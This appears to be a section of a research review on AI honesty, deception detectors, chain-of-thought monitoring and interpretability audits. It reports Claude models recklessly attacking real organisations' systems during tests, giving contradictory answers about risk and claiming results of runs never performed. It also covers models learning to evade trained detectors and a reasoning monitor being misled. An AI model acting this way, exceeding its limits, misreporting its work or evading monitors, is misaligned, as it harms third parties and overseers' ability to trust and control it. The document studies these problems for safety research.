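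*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) considers a middle position, in which developers train on some signals and reserve others for evaluation. It tentatively favours training on strong, varied signals. Reserving some signals resembles Cundy and Gleave's advice to hold back a monitor, but the reserved signals have to be different enough that a model trained to pass the others doesn't automatically pass them too.

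### What would settle it

The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. The reader who defended the ban wants developers to show, with a detector they have good reason to trust and have not trained on, that the model has improved and not just become harder to catch. He fears that in practice they will assume a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise. Nanda wants experiments on whether a new probe and other tools still work after training against an old probe, and on how much harder a probe is to defeat when the model receives only its score. Showing that a technique had broken some tool wouldn't persuade him that the technique was harmful unless it also failed at its purpose or the tool was one people really need. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to treat its loss as decisive.

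Cundy and Gleave's results partly support both sides, because training with a detector made some models honest and others deceptive in a way the detector missed. The researchers could tell these models apart because they knew which replies were false, but developers asking a model about its hidden goals don't know this. If they have already trained on their best detector, they need other evidence to tell whether their model lies 8% or 93% of the time.

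### What developers say they do

Developers' public commitments mostly concern models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against strongly optimising the CoT, because doing so can make a model's reasoning less readable without improving its behaviour. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a norm that developers should, all else equal, "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'".

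Activations have received less attention. Nanda says the current convention allows training on behaviour and discourages training on the chain of thought, while activations are left alone because nobody wants to make the effort. He thinks adding them to a frontier developer's training system would be too much trouble unless the benefit were large. One reader disagreed and estimated that it would take a few days at most. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers and human responders. It treats how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade monitoring as a separate problem.

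A policy of keeping a signal out of training can also fail because of mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

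## Would honest answers be enough for safety?

Suppose developers overcame all these difficulties, and a capable system reliably answered plain questions according to what it represented as true. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance this would be enough to deploy even a very powerful system safely. The system would not have to report its own motives or judge what is good.

### From plain questions to a goal

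In a predicted future, people might appear on camera to be safe and living normal lives. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe. But the camera might be pointing at a video, the people might be actors or lifelike machines, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. An honest system only has to say that the ordinary explanation is false. Borderline cases matter little here, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

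Such answers reveal whether people are safe, but a powerful system also has to choose between complicated plans with distant effects. Its user can't simply ask how good a plan's consequences are, because the answer might depend on things nobody yet understands, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the user delegate the judgement:

1. The system considers many possible actions, each leading to a different future. Most of these futures contain someone the user might trust to decide, usually the user a day later.
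2. The user asks plain questions about these people. If tomorrow's user has eaten in one future and missed a meal in another, today's user will probably prefer the first.
3. The user picks the person they would most like to delegate to.
4. The system predicts whom that person would pick by the same method, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for many rounds.
5. The system takes the action that, according to its predictions, the last person in the chain would like best.

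Each person judges only short-term outcomes, which they can understand. People later in the chain have had time to learn, so they can judge consequences that today's user can't. The system can keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide what they want, so it doesn't have to predict their conclusions in detail.

The argument assumes that a system can do all this while keeping people reasonably happy, that people will accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them, and that both the people and the system reason sensibly. Small errors could also add up over a long chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices today shape who they will be when they choose tomorrow. They are less sure that the system could answer the necessary what-if questions, such as what someone would think next week if it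 acted differently today.

Manipulation is a harder problem. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advert that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Plain questions would reveal nothing wrong, because the viewer is safe and well throughout. The narrow version of ELK can't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands.

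Christiano and colleagues would therefore compare many futures that looked equally good to the viewer beforehand. If the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 adverts and only one would lead to a life of paperclips, the system should give that outcome little weight. But this could go wrong if the system considered every mixture of gases that people might breathe, because most mixtures might slowly drive them mad and sanity would look like the exception. The system would therefore also need to favour conditions like those people are adapted to. The researchers call this approach their best guess and expect it to need much more work.

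Even if developers carried out the plan perfectly, they might still train a system that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards. Christiano and colleagues expect a solution to ELK to help with this problem too, because in both cases training has to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

### Inspecting a model before release

Honest communication could also serve a more modest purpose, helping developers catch mistakes before they release a model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is another researcher's account of what Olah thought when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In his view, interpretability gives developers a second chance, because they can inspect a model with every tool they have before releasing it and, if it has learnt the wrong thing, discard it and try again.

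Olah wanted audits to find problems reliably, so his team practised on planted faults. One researcher might alter an image classifier so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Olah thought audits would help as long as the model wasn't trying to deceive the tools. He expected models' concepts to become clearer as models approached human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpassed it. If he is right, audits will become harder once models surpass human ability, which is when audits will matter most.

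Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has said he could imagine feeling good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training. Without that feedback, developers would have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try, and he doubts people can get much right on the first try. He doesn't think the tools would be enough by themselves, because leading developers would also have to use them and have a clear idea of what kind of model they were trying to produce.

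### The case for a portfolio

In 2025 Nanda argued against a view he had once held, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The case for that view is that a deceptive system can output whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has deep problems of its own. Because of superposition and the errors in current tools, researchers who find no deception can't be sure they didn't miss it. He asked whether being sure would require understanding 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99%.

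One reader replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but said that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda disagreed with the first reader because, by researchers' current standard of understanding, an explanation built from features might seem complete but still include something nobody had understood, for example in the exact strengths of the features. He thought he might agree under a stricter definition, but his main concern was whether such understanding was achievable.

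Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to make a superintelligent system reliably safe either. He recommends combining imperfect methods, several of which need no access to activations. Testers could ask many copies of a model the same question and look for contradictions. They could also edit a model's chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, or give it a tempting chance to misbehave. He thinks this combination could do a lot to make the first very powerful systems safer, since they should be easier to control than later ones.

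Interpretability adds most to a set of safety methods when it fails on different cases from the others. Suppose two methods each catch 80% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 4% of deceptive models, compared with 20% if they miss the same ones.

Nanda was writing about deception, but a model can also cause harm without meaning to. One reader pointed out that a system might confine people because it judged this to be good for them, so a search for hostile thoughts would find nothing. A model may also be unable to report its own goals. Christiano and colleagues' proposal partly avoids both difficulties because it relies on asking the system what will happen to people rather than what it wants. But someone still has to ask about the right outcome, and the system must have worked out the answer.

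### Harm without concealment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth and identified two kinds of misalignment, which were biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

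Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of harm without deception. It recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. If someone had asked whether the target was real, an honest answer would have given them reason to stop the test, but the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without anyone asking.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly identified real-world evidence in only about 1% of its steps. If the original sincerely believed it was in a simulation, an honest answer would have been false. Fresh copies might have given a warning that the original did not.

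Recognising the danger might not have been enough to stop the model. Anthropic reran it from a point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, after adding evidence that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new evidence. Telling the model explicitly that it was on the public internet did make it abandon its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier.

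Whether Mythos 5 was honest is less clear. When asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of cases if told that its answer was a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it then denied any risk in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. The contradictory answers can't all have been honest. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and another interpretability tool gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

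In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Even so, its researchers trust interpretability tools less than the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions, because they have less experience with the tools.

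Other safeguards could have prevented the harm whether or not the models were honest. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. In later tests, its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that checked the written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. These are Anthropic's own conclusions, and it has given METR, an AI evaluation organisation, access for an independent investigation.

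### What honesty leaves untested

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how transparency and behavioural tests could work together. The main difficulty is that people can't safely test whether a system would refuse a real chance to seize control. They have to predict its behaviour from situations where it has no such chance, and they may not survive a wrong prediction. He breaks the problem into four steps:

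1. Get the system to follow instructions in situations that are safe to test, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour.
3. Make sure it will still follow instructions when dangerous options become available.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing control.

Honest answers would help most with the first two steps. They could reveal cheating that evaluators can't see and expose a system that behaves well only to gain people's trust. Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest, because a careful deceiver behaves just like a trustworthy system. He worries that even moderately successful transparency tools could miss catastrophic cases. Understanding the model thoroughly may be too hard in practice, and it may be impossible in principle if very capable systems use concepts that people can't understand.

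The third step remains even if the system is completely honest, because a sincere promise to refuse power is only a prediction. Power might corrupt an AI system, as it does some people, or new options might expose a weakness in its training that no one, including the system, had noticed.

Honesty would still make this step easier to study. Carlsmith imagines training a system not to press a button that would give it more computing power. Its developers want to know whether it will still refuse when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of training, then test the system with those fans. If the system isn't trying to mislead its developers, good results in these tests are strong evidence of how it will behave with Dolphins fans. But a real opportunity to seize power might differ from every safe test in ways that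 matter. Carlsmith hopes that systems that pass the first two steps could help with the research needed for the third.

### The weight of internal readings in release decisions

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, describe how it used interpretability tools in 2026.

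In its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Anthropic nevertheless assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. After the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The tools had detected a related problem, but Anthropic had not realised how serious it could become.

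Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after the incidents, not to anything it found in the new model's activations.

An investigator based on Claude did examine those activations, using an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its output or went beyond it. In one case, the model wrote that a game-playing program had won "in my runs", although it had never run the program. The NLA's text described the model as inventing the experiment. In other cases, the model apparently thought a scenario was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. After people reviewed the results, Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

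Anthropic used these readings to check whether its assessment of the model's behaviour was reliable. The check was limited because all the activations came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged most of the conversations. This fits the weak hope for lie detectors better than the strong one.

Honesty was not a condition of release either. On the MASK benchmark, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert claims it knew were false, such as that the moon landing was faked, if the system prompt asked it to and it judged that they would do little harm. Earlier in the year, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities.

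By the end of 2026, Anthropic's tools had found real problems, including some that the models' outputs didn't reveal. That is progress towards Amodei's aim, but the incidents are evidence against the claim that the tools reliably detect most problems. Nobody can calculate what share of problems the tools detect without knowing how many they have missed.

### Whose goals the system serves

The owner of an honest AI system may still use its answers badly. One reader of the 2022 scenario asked what would happen if bad actors built the first aligned systems, or if well-meaning people built them and had no idea what to do next. The reader thought an aligned system might help its owners decide, but was nervous about relying on that. The reply called this a fair criticism and said the post did not address every problem with each scenario because doing so would have made it much longer.

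Delegation doesn't solve the problem, because the chain starts with whoever controls the system. Christiano and colleagues assume that this person is basically reasonable. A dictator could use the same procedure to choose successors who shared his aims, and honest answers would help him find them. The people in control can also be misinformed. Those running Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, wrongly believed that the models had no internet access and told them so.

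Another reader asked whether success with one aligned system would last, since someone else might build an unaligned one. One author replied that the most realistic good outcome was a mixture of approaches that never felt fully stable, much like the control of nuclear weapons. Real stability would probably require very strict governance, such as preventing all but one group from building the most powerful systems, or enough trust for rivals to build them together.
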